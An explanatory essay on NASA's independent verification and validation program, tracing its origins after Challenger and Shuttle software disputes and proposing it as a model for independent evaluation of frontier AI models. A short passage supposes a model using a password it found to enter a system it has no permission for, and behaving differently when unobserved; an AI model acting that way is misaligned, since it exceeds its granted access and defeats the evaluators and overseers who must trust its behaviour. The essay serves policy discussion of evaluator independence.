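# NASA's Independent Verification and Validation as a Model for AI Evaluator Independence

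## What is independent verification and validation, and why did NASA adopt it?

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), an organization checks a system that a different organization built. Engineers apply it mostly to software whose failure could kill people or destroy expensive equipment. NASA has run an IV&V program, based in Fairmont, West Virginia, since 1993. According to NASA (2023), the program's teams have worked on missions including the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes and the Perseverance Mars rover.

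The companies that build the most advanced AI models still run most of the tests themselves. Anyone who wants outsiders to do more of the testing has to say how independent they should be, and in what respects. NASA has had to answer the same question about the people who check its spacecraft software for more than thirty years.

### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system matches its written specification. Validation is checking that the system does what its users need in real operation, including where the specification is wrong or incomplete. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science and engineering, made a similar distinction in *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), describing validation as a comparison of the system with its operational goals. *SWE-141*, an entry in NASA's software handbook,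 defines the aim of independent verification and validation (IV&V) as finding out whether the developers built the right system and built it correctly. The checkers ask whether the software will do what it should, avoid doing what it should not, and respond as expected under adverse conditions.

Software can meet its specification and still fail in use, as a Space Shuttle flight in May 1992 showed. Endeavour, on its first flight, had to meet an Intelsat communications satellite in orbit so that the crew could repair it. An onboard routine calculated the engine firings for the approach by refining a solution until it fell within set limits. The software stored the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision but the limits in single precision, which has roughly half as many digits. Because of this mismatch, the routine never reached a solution. NASA nearly called off the repair, but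 saved it by sending the Shuttle a suitable value from the ground.

The National Research Council traced the problem to erroneous requirements. Inspectors at the software contractors compared one description of the software with a more detailed one, such as a module's requirements with its design. They generally did not ask whether the requirements suited the computers and other software the module would run on. Code can pass all of these inspections and still fail in orbit. In this case the software passed verification but failed validation, although the committee did not describe it in those terms.

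Working engineers often treat verification and validation as one activity. The General Accounting Office (GAO, 1991), which audited federal agencies for Congress, called the difference unimportant except to theorists. It also quoted a 1983 industry standard that defined validation as checking finished software against its requirements. Under that definition, the faulty Endeavour requirement would have passed, because nobody would have checked the requirement itself. The broader definition is the useful one when the people writing a specification cannot foresee every situation the system will encounter.

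### Why the developer should not do both alone

Relying only on a developer's own checks is a problem, but those checks are very valuable. The people doing them already know the system, which saves time and money. Air Force representatives told the National Research Council that the further a checking team is from the developers, the longer its findings take to reach them.

One reason is that developers and checkers in the same company work in the same surroundings and absorb the same habits, so the checkers may well miss the same possibilities as the developers. The National Research Council called this a vulnerability to errors of omission. The first solution proposed also tends to steer everyone's later thinking, particularly when it comes from the customer. And each company has reason to look hardest at its own components. IBM wrote the Shuttle's primary flight software and Rockwell wrote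 the backup, so both companies could miss errors in how the two interacted. After the Endeavour trouble, the organizations involved blamed one another for the bad requirement.

Large, late changes to software need more checking, but managers are most tempted to cut checking when changes come late. The National Research Council warned that deadlines and tight budgets could push NASA's managers to do this. Checkers who share an employer with the developers also face milder pressure from colleagues who want the process to run smoothly.

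Developers also have a stake in the result. *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, describes developers as having an "inherent conflict" in proving that their own software works. NASA had made a similar point in a 1989 guidebook, which GAO quoted in criticizing the agency two years later. According to the guidebook, independent checkers should have no stake in the software's success or failure, and should belong neither to the developer nor to the acquirer, the organization that orders and accepts the system. An acquirer that has promised a launch date can want a favorable result as much as the developer does.

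These arguments rest mostly on incentives. A National Research Council committee that examined the Shuttle's software process in 1992 reported no case in which peer pressure or institutional loyalty had stifled a warning. It still thought the risk was significant, and wanted people outside the development organizations whose job was to question the developers' conclusions.

### From the Challenger accident to West Virginia

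A hardware failure led NASA to adopt independent software checking. On January 28, 1986, a seal in a joint of one of the Space Shuttle Challenger's solid rocket boosters failed, and the Shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing its seven crew members. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, investigated both the seal and the organization that had kept flying with it. Engineers had found one case of damage or gas leakage at the seals in these joints during the first nine Shuttle flights. More than half the missions from the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, which was Challenger's last, had some damage or leakage, but nobody in NASA's safety organization had put these figures together.

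The commissioners noticed that after many hours of testimony no witness had mentioned the safety staff. On the eve of the launch, no safety representative took part in the teleconference between NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center and Thiokol, the company that made the boosters. The chain of command partly explained this. At Marshall, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. At the Kennedy Space Center, most safety groups reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the Shuttle for flight. The commissioners also described unrelenting pressure from an accelerating flight schedule.

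The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident asked NASA to create a safety office that was independent of the agency's other programs and reported directly to its Administrator, and NASA did so. The commission also asked for an audit panel, appointed by the National Research Council, to verify the agency's review of Shuttle hazards. Attention to software came mainly from this panel. The commission had concentrated on the direct causes of the accident, although one member, the physicist Richard Feynman, objected in an appendix to suggestions from NASA management that the agency could cut back expensive software tests so late in the Shuttle's life. He pointed out that small changes to one part of a program can cause errors in another.

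The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (January 1988) found that IBM, which developed the Shuttle's flight software, also carried out what NASA called "independent" verification and validation. A separate IBM group, which did not report to the development manager, did the checking. NASA then tested the software in a laboratory at the Johnson Space Center, and considered it a strength that several groups and facilities were involved.

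NASA's results supported its case. The panel judged the process well run and wanted the agency to keep it. Engineers typically found an average of one error in roughly half a million lines of flight code after the final inspection before delivery, and the software had never caused a problem in operation. But the panel objected to how the work was organized. NASA staff and contractors at Johnson worked so closely together that their roles blurred, which helped teamwork but weakened the checks. The center's own safety office had too few people to review much software. For military aircraft, by contrast, a wholly separate organization handled both certification and software IV&V. For airliners, the Federal Aviation Administration relied on engineers who worked for the manufacturers but answered to the government for that part of their work.

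The panel therefore recommended that NASA place responsibility for approving software IV&V in entities separate from the Shuttle program and from the NASA centers that developed and operated the Shuttle. This would not only take the work away from IBM but also move control away from the part of NASA that was IBM's customer. The panel did not base the recommendation on a software failure or wait for an accident to justify it.

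NASA's Shuttle managers were slow to accept independent checking of their software. In March 1988 the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology pressed the agency to act, and in May NASA expanded a contract with Intermetrics to check the Shuttle's software, which the company had not developed. A steering group of NASA officials and contractors met once, in June, and broadly agreed that more oversight would help, but the group lapsed after its chairman moved to another program. By early 1991 the Shuttle office planned to end the independent checking. GAO reported that Intermetrics had made 219 recommendations and that the office had acted on six. NASA had ruled that 133 of the others were invalid or required no software change, and the rest were pending or deferred.

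Shuttle officials took those figures as evidence that the contract added little. They had some reason to, since Intermetrics had not disputed NASA's handling of any recommendation. But the Shuttle office was deciding which findings about its own software counted. GAO rejected the office's view that the existing arrangement was independent enough. It noted that IBM's heads of software development and of verification and validation reported to the same supervisor, and it urged NASA to put independent checkers outside the Shuttle office's control.

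When NASA asked the National Research Council for another opinion, the Shuttle office was already planning to end IV&V by October 1992 to save $3.2 million a year out of more than $100 million spent on flight software. In July 1992, the Council advised against ending it, largely because the outside checkers had found potentially catastrophic errors that the developers' own process had missed. NASA kept the contract and made IV&V a permanent part of the Shuttle program.

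Congress had meanwhile chosen West Virginia as the site for a wider effort. NASA's appropriation for fiscal year 1992, which became law in October 1991, required the agency to provide $10 million to West Virginia University for an IV&V facility, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. The 1988 panel had asked for separate responsibility but had not mentioned a facility in West Virginia. NASA awarded the grant in January 1992, construction began that summer, and the agency established the IV&V Program in 1993. NASA says the Fairmont building opened in October 1993 with a skeleton staff, while the inspector general says it was completed in May 1994.

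The program's first documented work, in January 1994, was on the International Space Station. GAO's *Space Station* (1992) had found that NASA had no independent checking for the planned station's critical flight software. The Shuttle, whose software had started the dispute, came under the Fairmont program only in 1997. NASA now describes the program as a direct result of recommendations by the Challenger commission and the National Research Council. That description is fair, but it leaves out how hard the Shuttle office had resisted paying for independent checks.

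### The comparison with AI

Comparing this history with AI requires a few terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer usually publishes it with a system card, a report describing the model's tests and their results. A third-party evaluator is an organization outside the developer that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety practices.

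Some tests measure a model's capabilities, which are the things it is able to do, such as finding a security flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it. Others measure its propensities, which are the things it tends to do when it has the choice. For example, a model repairing a program might come across a password to a system it has no permission to enter. A propensity test would measure whether the model uses the password, not just whether it is able to.

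Propensity is usually harder to establish than capability. Breaking into a test system shows that a model can do it, but if a model leaves the password alone, the evaluator still has to judge what it would do with other instructions, higher stakes or no sign that anyone was watching. Evaluators also have less to check a model's behavior against. The Shuttle's programmers worked from written requirements, even if some were wrong, but nobody can write down in advance how a general-purpose model should act in every situation it will meet. Much of the work is therefore closer to validation than to verification, and developers have the most trouble seeing their own assumptions in validation.

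AI developers still do most of this testing on their own models, as IBM once did on its own software. NASA eventually looked for checkers who had their own understanding of the system, chose for themselves what to examine, and had a budget the developer didn't control. Would the same approach work for examining what a model tends to do?

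## What do technical, managerial and financial independence require?

The group that checked Shuttle software inside IBM did not report to the development manager, so NASA had some grounds for calling its work independent. GAO disagreed because it applied a stricter standard of independence. The National Research Council committee that reviewed the software in 1992 defined independence as the checkers' freedom to work without interference or restraint. It called independence the most misunderstood feature of IV&V and divided it into technical, managerial and financial independence. A team can have one kind and lack another, as several Shuttle teams did.

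### Technical independence

Checkers have technical independence if they took no part in developing the system and form their own view of the problem it has to solve and how to solve it. The National Research Council wanted them to form that view without any influence from the developers. It also wanted the team to have people who already know the system, or who have enough related engineering experience to learn it quickly.

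Technical independence protects against errors that everyone close to the design has stopped noticing. If a programmer assumes that a sensor can never return a negative reading, the code, tests and review checklist will probably all depend on that assumption. A checker who learned the system from the programmer is likely to accept it too, while one who started from the sensor's manual and the mission's needs might question it.

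If checkers use the developer's tools, they can miss the same mistakes. For example, if a flight simulator models the atmosphere incorrectly, software with a matching error will pass every test on that simulator, whoever runs the test. The committee therefore wanted checkers to use or build their own test and analysis tools. This is often impractical, since few projects can afford a second simulator or a second compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions). Checkers may then share the developer's tools, but they should first run extra qualification tests to find tool faults that could hide software faults.

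Intermetrics, the outside company that checked the Shuttle's flight software, also supplied its compiler. When the software moved from 16-bit to 20-bit memory addresses, programmers mistakenly used some address bits that the processor needed for its internal instructions. Running the resulting code could have sent the computer to unknown locations in memory. Intermetrics filed five reports on the problem, and according to the National Research Council, the fix involved only documentation and the compiler. The check worked, but no one would choose this arrangement when designing a program from scratch, because a company has some reason to overlook faults in its own product.

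### Managerial independence

Managerial independence means the checkers belong to an organization outside both the contractor that writes the software and the program that manages its development. The checkers also decide for themselves which parts of the system to analyze and test, which techniques to use, when to do the work (within the system's overall schedule), and which technical problems to pursue.

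If checkers lack these powers, the people whose work they check can steer the examination. A manager can prevent a finding by keeping the checkers away from the code where they would have made it. The fourth decision matters because a program can also let the checkers look wherever they like and then rule that most of what they found doesn't count. The definition doesn't, however, give checkers the power to order a repair or stop a launch.

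The National Research Council also wanted checkers to present their findings to the developers and to the managers of the whole system at the same time. That way, the developers could not get a finding dropped or weakened before anyone with authority over them had heard of it, and the engineers who could fix the fault would not hear about it late.

### Financial independence

Financial independence requires someone outside both the contractor and the program to control the checkers' budget. Otherwise, when development runs over budget, the program can take money from the checkers, who then cannot finish their work. Even the threat of a cut may make them less thorough or less blunt.

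When Intermetrics took on IV&V for the Shuttle in 1988, it had funding for 40 people. By the time of the National Research Council committee's review, it had funding for 24 and covered six areas instead of fifteen, according to figures the company provided. Its staff still checked guidance and navigation, the main engine controller, and a few other central functions, but no longer covered the management of redundant equipment, the launch processing systems or the flight software tools. Technical independence requires checking shared tools, so a budget cut that ends those checks reduces technical independence too.

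This could happen without anyone being hostile to IV&V. The Shuttle office told the committee that it would keep a robust IV&V program if funding were not an issue. But IV&V shared a budget with everything else the office wanted to do, and the office thought the money would be better spent on other things.

### Four forms of IV&V

The National Research Council described four common ways of organizing the work. The table shows how much of each kind of independence they keep.

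| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A team outside the developer, reporting to a part of the customer's organization that is not directly involved in development | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Modified | A separate company, with the same managers directing and funding both it and the developers | Partly | Partly | No |
| Internal | A group within the developer, reporting to a different level of management from the programmers | Partly | Partly | No |
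| Embedded | A group within the developer, reporting to the same managers as the programmers | No | No | No |

Classical IV&V does not require a separate institution. For its Trident submarines, the US Navy had one naval laboratory develop software and another check it, with separate management, funding and technical staff. The committee's definition is looser than that in NASA's 1989 guidebook, which called for checkers who belonged to neither the developer nor the acquirer. The committee allows them to belong to the acquirer, as long as they report to a part of it that is not directly involved in building the system.

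In the modified form, one organization, either the customer or a contractor it has hired, manages the development of the entire system, including the checking. The modified and internal forms get the same marks in the table, but the modified form gives checkers some protection because they work for a different company under their own contract. Internal checkers have no such contract, though they start out knowing the system better.

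Embedded checkers attend the same reviews as the programmers and use the same checklists. They can report a problem almost immediately, but they may also go along with a faulty group decision without noticing. Any independence they have comes from their own diligence and integrity.

NASA's Shuttle office used the word "embedded" for the whole development process, including reviews by NASA's own organizations and excluding only the outside IV&V contractors. The committee found this very confusing. The word has a different meaning in AI, where an "embedded assessment" is one in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access like an employee's.

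### How the Shuttle's checkers fit

The Shuttle's software went through several layers of checking, none of which took the classical form. Two outside contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, worked in the modified form and reported to NASA's Shuttle program at the same level as the companies whose software they checked. IBM and the other developers had internal teams, and some of their checking was embedded.

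The National Research Council counted the Johnson Space Center's safety office as managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the center's director, not to the program. But the office was not financially independent, because the Shuttle office paid for part of its IV&V work. Its managerial independence was also limited, since Johnson was one of the centers that developed the Shuttle's software. The committee wanted responsibility for IV&V to lie outside both the program and those centers.

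A control board in the Shuttle program decided which functions the outside contractors could investigate. Intermetrics concentrated on the software for ascent and descent, and looked at other parts only when the program identified them as a pressing issue.

Limited funding affected the review of the routine that later nearly ended Endeavour's satellite repair. After a report of a problem with arithmetic precision, the board asked the developers and Intermetrics to look for similar cases. Intermetrics built a tool to find places where the software assigned a value of one precision to a variable of another, and found more than 3,400 in the primary flight software. It lacked the time and money to search the backup software. Intermetrics sorted the assignments by which digits they lost, if any, and analyzed all those that lost digits. But before an earlier Shuttle flight, STS-39, the program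 office had cut the detailed investigation back to safety-critical functions to save money. The rendezvous routine was not classed as safety-critical, so nobody examined its loss of precision in detail.

The National Research Council thought that Intermetrics might well have found the error if it had been free to continue, or at least have recommended resolving every mismatch. This judgment is counterfactual. Intermetrics told the committee that it had done the search as systems engineering, not in its role as IV&V contractor. A fully independent team would also have had a limited budget and might have started with the safety-critical functions too. But it would have made that choice itself, and if it thought the budget was too small, it could have appealed to someone outside the program, whereas Intermetrics had no higher authority to appeal to.

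The committee still found the arrangement valuable and effective, and described it as a compromise between independence and close teamwork. It asked NASA to also give the checkers managerial and financial independence from the control board. By then NASA had kept IV&V, but the contractors still reported to the Shuttle office.

### The current rules

The general engineering standard for this work is IEEE 1012, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The current edition, published in August 2025, covers hardware and whole systems as well as software (IEEE, 2025). An appendix to the 2004 edition defined the three kinds of independence in nearly the same terms as the 1993 committee (IEEE, 2005). It added that checkers must be able to report to program management without the developers' prior approval, and it relaxed the rule on tools by exempting off-the-shelf products with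 a long history of use from qualification tests.

IEEE rated the modified form more favorably than the committee had, crediting it with full technical and financial independence and conditional managerial independence. It gave the financial rating because the managing organization sets aside a separate budget for the checkers. The Shuttle's history suggests that this rating is too generous. Intermetrics had its own contract, but the office that paid for it could still shrink the work and plan to end it. IEEE's own definition of financial independence depends on who controls the budget, and setting aside a separate budget leaves the managing organization in control.

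In the 2004 edition, IEEE also tied the form of IV&V to four levels of software, based on how serious an error would be and how likely the conditions for it were. IEEE noted that regulations and other standards generally require classical IV&V at the highest level, where an error could cause deaths or the loss of the mission. It considered the modified form appropriate one level down. By that scale, the Shuttle's flight software should have had classical IV&V.

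NASA has its own definitions in NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022), numbered NASA-STD-8739.8B. They cover the same three kinds of independence, but the wording is looser than the committee's in some places:

- The definition of technical independence does not mention separate tools. A note to a later requirement merely allows for checking the analysis tools that the developers use.
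- Checkers choose what to analyze, how and when, but the definition leaves out the choice of which problems to pursue. A separate requirement partly makes up for this, since the checkers must ensure that the project addresses the defects they identify.
- Findings must reach both developers and program managers "in a timely manner", which is weaker than at the same time. As in IEEE 1012, the developers cannot demand to approve them first.
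- A group outside the development organization must control the budget, though this need not be the checkers themselves. NASA adds that the funding should be enough for them to complete their work.

NASA also requires the checkers to negotiate a plan with the project they are checking. The plan sets out which software behaviors they will examine, by what methods and how rigorously, and NASA's safety authority must agree to it. Negotiation is practical because the checkers cannot examine everything and depend on the project for documents and code. But it gives the project a say in choices that the definition of managerial independence leaves to the checkers. The project's staff may also monitor the checkers' plans, review their source data and audit their methods.

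The rule that makes IV&V compulsory is SWE-141, part of NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2. NASA (2022) put the current revision, D, into effect on March 8, 2022, and it expires on March 8, 2027. Program managers must ensure that three groups of projects have IV&V:

- Category 1 projects, which include human spaceflight, projects with a life-cycle cost above $1 billion, and projects with significant radioactive material.
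- Category 2 projects with a payload in one of NASA's two strictest risk classes, A or B. Category 2 covers projects costing between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper ones to which NASA gives high priority.
- Any other project that the head of a mission directorate selects. The directorates are the parts of NASA that run its missions.

The cost limits come from NASA's software handbook, which takes them from revision E of the agency's project management rules. The requirement applies from Key Decision Point A, an early review at which NASA assesses whether a project is feasible enough to keep funding.

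Revision D gives the power to add projects to the list to the mission directorates, which have their own budgets and launch dates to protect. Under the two previous revisions, that power belonged to NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, an official outside the missions. The handbook's guidance still mentions that the safety chief may direct additional projects to have IV&V, but the text of the requirement does not.

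The safety chief does keep control over exceptions. Under NASA's *SWE-223*, a project that wants to reduce or avoid the required IV&V must justify its request in writing. An IV&V advisory board reviews the request and makes a recommendation, and the chief of safety and mission assurance makes the final decision. NASA reasons that the chief is removed from the project's daily pressures. A mission directorate therefore cannot excuse a project that the rule already covers, though it can decline to add a borderline one.

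NASA's arrangement is weaker on financial independence. The present rule grew out of a 2012 recommendation by NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The panel wanted the agency to define how critical software must be before IV&V becomes mandatory, and then either fund the work or have a named person formally accept the risk. NASA adopted the idea, and its policy is to fund and manage IV&V independently of the project. But if the central program cannot afford to cover a project that qualifies, the project has to pay for IV&V itself or obtain a waiver. A project that pays for its own IV&V may also control how much it gets, which financial independence is supposed to prevent.

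### Distance and delay

Separating checkers from developers can also delay findings. Representatives of the Air Force's Aeronautical Systems Division told the National Research Council that IV&V had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. They believed that the mere presence of a capable checking team made developers more careful. But they also reported that findings arrived later as the checkers' distance from the developers grew. They based this on the Air Force's experience rather than on measurements, but it makes sense, because checkers who don't attend the developers' meetings learn of changes late and their reports have to pass through more hands.

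NASA notes that IV&V helps most when its results keep pace with development, because changes cost more once a project has formally locked in a design or a piece of code. By then the launch is also closer, and managers have more reason to accept a fault than to repair it.

In classical IV&V, the checkers work in parallel with development and pass their results straight to the engineers, but a different part of the customer's organization manages and pays them. The National Research Council thought this exchange with the engineers was the most valuable part of the work, and warned against judging a team only by the number of errors it found.

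IEEE added a fifth form, integrated IV&V, in which the checkers work alongside the developers, review unfinished work and comment during the developers' own inspections. Their daily work is much like an embedded team's, but their managers and budget are independent of the developer. IEEE accepted that working so closely with the developers could weaken the checkers' technical independence, but thought the faster feedback made up for it.

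Even in the classical form, two of the committee's aims are in tension. It wanted checkers to form their understanding without influence from the developers, but also to work closely with them. Checkers who attend design meetings hear the designers' reasons, and after enough meetings those reasons can start to seem obvious. As a partial remedy, NASA's checkers use early documents, such as concept studies, operations plans and requirements, to work out for themselves what the project has committed to deliver. They then judge the detailed technical work against that understanding. But the development team supplies those documents, so a mistake in them can mislead the checkers too.

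## How do NASA's independent teams examine software, and what have they caught?

NASA's IV&V teams write down their own understanding of a mission, keep it up to date, and check everything else against it. The internal procedure for this work, NASA's *IVV 09-1* (2023), dates from 1997 and is based on the IEEE 1012 standard. It covers every stage from the first concept documents to the operators' instructions, and the stages often overlap.

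### One engagement from start to finish

The Curiosity rover, which landed on Mars in 2012 as part of the Mars Science Laboratory mission, sleeps at night and runs a wake-up sequence every Martian day. *Fault Management Architectures and the Challenges of Providing Software Assurance* (Savarino, Fitz et al., 2015) gives a simplified account of how an IV&V team checked that sequence. The team judged the sequence critical and chose to test the claim that the rover would always wake up in a safe configuration.

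Before testing anything, a team writes a plan. The team schedules its tasks around the project's reviews and arranges access to the developer's documents and records of known problems. Some of this material is proprietary or classified, so analysts may need clearances, which take time. The team also searches its files on earlier missions for relevant information, and it revises the plan when the project's schedule or design changes.

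In the first technical check, analysts look for false assumptions in the concept, meaning the solution the project has chosen. If the project wants to reuse software from an older mission, they ask whether it suits the new one. They also check that the project has identified the hazards that software could cause. Savarino and colleagues report that on one deep-space mission, the team checked whether the project had identified a hardware safeguard against every such hazard, and concluded that it had, "with one exception".

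Analysts next check that each requirement is correct, clear and testable, and that the whole set is complete and consistent. They read requirements together because a single goal may depend on several of them. They also trace each high-level requirement down to the detailed ones beneath it, looking for anything the project has omitted and for features nobody asked for.

Teams examine test plans before the developer runs the tests. They check whether the planned inputs include extreme, rare and invalid values, and whether the simulators are accurate enough to produce meaningful results. NASA tightened this stage in 2021 because its analysts had overlooked some requirements within their scope. The analysts had concentrated on requirements that the project would verify by testing, and had neglected those it would verify by other methods, such as inspection and demonstration.

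When they reach the design, analysts check that it meets the requirements, controls known hazards and uses correctly derived algorithms. They then compare the code with the design, using software tools and manual inspection, and make sure that someone has explained any unexpected test result. In *Bill Jackson*, a 2006 NASA Tech Briefs interview, the IV&V facility's deputy director stressed that his analysts understood the requirements before they read any code. They also looked for weak spots that the project's own testers might not think to test. NASA's software assurance standard now requires IV&V teams to independently test every software requirement connected with a hazard.

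Work can continue after launch, when teams check that the operating procedures and training match the software, that engineers understand any odd behavior in flight, and that later changes don't create new problems. Analysts may have to redo earlier work because of something discovered at any stage.

The team reviewed the requirements, design, code and test documents for the rover's wake-up sequence. It found only low-severity issues and told the project that the rover would wake up safely. The project had good reason to want this kind of result, although it adds almost nothing to a count of serious defects.

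### Three questions

At every stage, analysts ask NASA's three questions about each capability. For the rover, they ask whether it will wake up as it should, whether the wake-up sequence could also trigger something unintended, and whether the rover would recover if something failed during the sequence.

Developers can usually use their requirements to check whether a system does what it should. Checking whether it does anything it should not is harder because nobody can list every unwanted behavior, so analysts look for code and design features that no requirement explains.

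The third question covers cases that the Shuttle's developers tended to neglect. The National Research Council found that the developers' inspections considered crew errors, hardware failures and other abnormal conditions only in a few narrow contexts. It cited a NASA-sponsored study by Herbert Hecht, which found that rare conditions were the leading cause of errors that emerged late in the testing of two versions of the Shuttle's software. Hecht estimated that handling rare conditions better during design and early testing could prevent more than half of all failures, and more than two-thirds of the most severe ones.

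For Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, the IV&V staff built a simulator to investigate such cases. It runs the flight and ground software of the rocket, the Orion crew capsule and the launch site together, so analysts can inject a fault and watch how the combined system responds. Whitman and Starn explain in *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety* that ordinary testing covers only a limited number of abnormal situations and faults spanning several systems are especially hard to study on paper.

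All three questions assume that someone can say what the software should do. They are also easier to answer if the software does the same thing each time. Jackson said in 2006 that NASA had started to use neural networks, whose results could vary, and that this was "brand new" to the IV&V program. The program had by then spent about three years researching how to check them.

### Choosing what to examine

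According to NASA's *8.06*, a handbook entry on overseeing IV&V, a developer's software team is orders of magnitude larger than the IV&V team. About a hundred people cover the six development efforts in Artemis. Jackson said his staff never examined all of a mission's software. Much of the work's value therefore depends on choosing the right parts to examine.

In NASA's basic method, analysts list what the system must be able to do and score each capability on how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Whitman and Starn, who work on the program for the contractor SAIC, describe a version in which analysts score the worst consequence of a failure, how much the capability depends on software, and how likely the software is to contain defects.

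The first two scores determine how much confidence the team wants in a capability. The third determines how much confidence it has before doing any work, since complicated code or poor development practices are reasons for doubt. The team's work has to close the gap between the confidence it has and the confidence it wants. The table illustrates this with four capabilities of an imaginary crewed capsule, using made-up numbers.

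| Capability | Consequence (1–5) | Dependence on software (1–5) | Likelihood of defects (1–5) | Confidence wanted | Confidence at start | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape during a failed launch | 5 | 5 | 4 | 95% | 60% | 35 |
| Docking | 4 | 4 | 3 | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| Sending camera images to Earth | 2 | 4 | 4 | 65% | 60% | 5 |
| Cabin temperature control | 5 | 2 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 0 |

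The team examines the escape software first. The camera software is just as likely to contain defects, but losing pictures would hurt nobody. A failure of temperature control could kill the crew, but this capsule controls temperature mostly with simple hardware, so the team does not examine the temperature software.

Suppose the team then studies the escape software until the gap falls to 10 points. Docking now has the largest gap, so analysts move there, even though they have not examined all of the escape software. NASA calls this "follow the risk". Whitman and Starn argue that further work on one capability eventually brings diminishing returns. Scores can also rise, for instance when analysts learn that a capability is more complicated than they had thought.

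The percentages express how far the team has reduced its doubts, given the methods it used, the quality of its evidence and the problems still open. They are less exact than they look, and Whitman and Starn warn that they are not success rates. A capability can reach its target and still contain a serious fault.

The ranking can also be wrong. The rendezvous routine that nearly prevented the satellite repair was not on the Shuttle's list of safety-critical functions. A team that examines only its highest-ranked items cannot discover that it ranked something too low. The National Research Council concluded that IV&V should also cover some non-critical functions.

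### How a finding is resolved

An analyst who finds a fault describes it in a technical issue memorandum and grades its severity. The IV&V program gives issues in the two most serious grades an extra review before sending them to the project, which should catch some false alarms.

The Shuttle program, for example, graded software errors by the harm they could do. A severity 1 error could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. A severity 2 error could threaten the mission's objectives, while the crew or controllers could work around a severity 3 error. Severities 4 and 5 covered very minor errors in code or documents. Severity 1N covered errors that could be life-threatening, but only if someone broke established procedures or the Shuttle exceeded its physical limits or suffered failures it was not designed to survive. The grades ignored likelihood, so a severity 1 error might need several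 unlikely failures before it did any harm.

Resolving a reported problem is partly a negotiation. *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness* (Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues, 1997) describes the process for a system that updated the Shuttle's flight data on launch day. In each report, the checkers stated the problem, recommended a correction and explained what could happen if nobody acted. The organization responsible had to reply formally. NASA, the developer, the IV&V contractor and quality assurance staff then reviewed the reply together. Safety-related reports stayed open until a suitable correction was in place. The checkers withdrew two of the 109 reports because the issues were invalid.

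For Artemis, the IV&V staff track every memorandum until it is closed, and open memoranda lower the team's confidence score for the related capability. IV&V teams must ensure that projects address the defects the teams report, though not necessarily by repairing them.

The Shuttle program could issue a waiver, which recorded a known error as an acceptable risk. The error would not delay a flight, though engineers might correct it later if they had time. Mission STS-52 had 50 waivers against the primary flight software, three of them for severity 1N errors.

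Waivers can be reasonable. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004), who studied Shuttle software under a subcontract from NASA's IV&V facility, point out that changing the code to fix a minor defect can itself endanger a mission. This argument is weaker when the defect could kill the crew, but even then the conditions that trigger it may be so rare that a hurried fix would be more dangerous.

On the Shuttle, a control board had the final say on software changes. The IV&V contractors took part in its discussions but could not overrule it. Today's teams assess the material for each major project review, report any serious open issues and recommend what the project should do next, but project managers make the decision.

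The same is true just before launch. Jackson described two final meetings, one held by the project and one by NASA's chief engineer and its chief of safety and mission assurance. At both, the IV&V program had to say which software it had examined and what concerns remained. NASA says such reviews are meant to help managers decide, and its procedure gives the team no power to stop a launch. The team's influence comes from the second meeting, where officials outside the project hear any objection directly, so a project manager who disagrees with the team cannot easily hide the disagreement.

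### What the teams have caught

The Shuttle provides the best public record of individual faults. According to the National Research Council, the outside contractors wrote or prompted 37 formal reports of software errors between starting work in 1988 and July 1992. Twelve of the errors were severity 1 and three were severity 1N. NASA's other checks had missed them. The software was already flying, and NASA was updating it about once a year.

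Four of the severity 1 errors involved the interaction between IBM's primary software and Rockwell's backup. One could have shut down all the main engines. The other three could have destroyed the Shuttle and killed the crew if the backup had taken over during an aborted ascent. The committee was concerned about how the two programs implemented the specification for their interaction, not about the specification itself. The companies' own tests had not examined this implementation well enough. Intermetrics was responsible for examining both programs.

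The contractors also found seven severity 1 errors in how the software defined and verified abort scenarios, the emergency procedures for cutting a flight short. One became a formal error report. The program waived the other six, so NASA knew about those dangers but did not remove them.

A third group of faults was in the run-time library for HAL/S, the main programming language of the Shuttle's flight software. Many programs use the standard functions in a run-time library, so one mistake there can affect otherwise correct routines. Intermetrics reported three errors in these functions and corrected three more.

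The launch-day update system had the most errors. Neal and colleagues counted 695 errors in 100 of the contractor's reports, and nearly half of the errors were in a single component. Their study does not grade the errors by severity, so the total could include anything from serious miscalculations to minor mistakes in documents.

Recent catches are harder to document. Whitman and Starn show that the amount of Orion software rated high-risk fell between 2019 and 2021 as the IV&V team worked through it, but they do not describe any particular fault the team found. The team also calculated the risk ratings itself, and the ratings fall when analysts complete their work, whether or not they find anything.

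### The verdict on the Shuttle program

The National Research Council based its advice to keep IV&V for the Shuttle on three questions: whether IV&V made the software better than the developers' process alone did, whether the improvement was worth the money, and whether NASA could get the same benefit more cheaply.

It answered yes to the first question, mainly because of the severity 1 errors, and said that the Shuttle's development process was "not adequate without IV&V". The Shuttle office acknowledged that the work had been valuable and effective.

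The committee compared IV&V's annual cost of $3.2 million with the potential losses from a software failure. Replacing Challenger had cost about $2 billion. On those figures, IV&V would pay for itself if it lowered the annual chance of losing a Shuttle by about one in 600, even without counting the crew's lives or the delay to later flights. The committee didn't calculate this threshold and thought nobody could accurately estimate the risk of a software accident. It also worried about how quickly the software was changing. The two most recent updates had altered 4.7% and 5.4% of the code, and the second had introduced the error that affected Endeavour.

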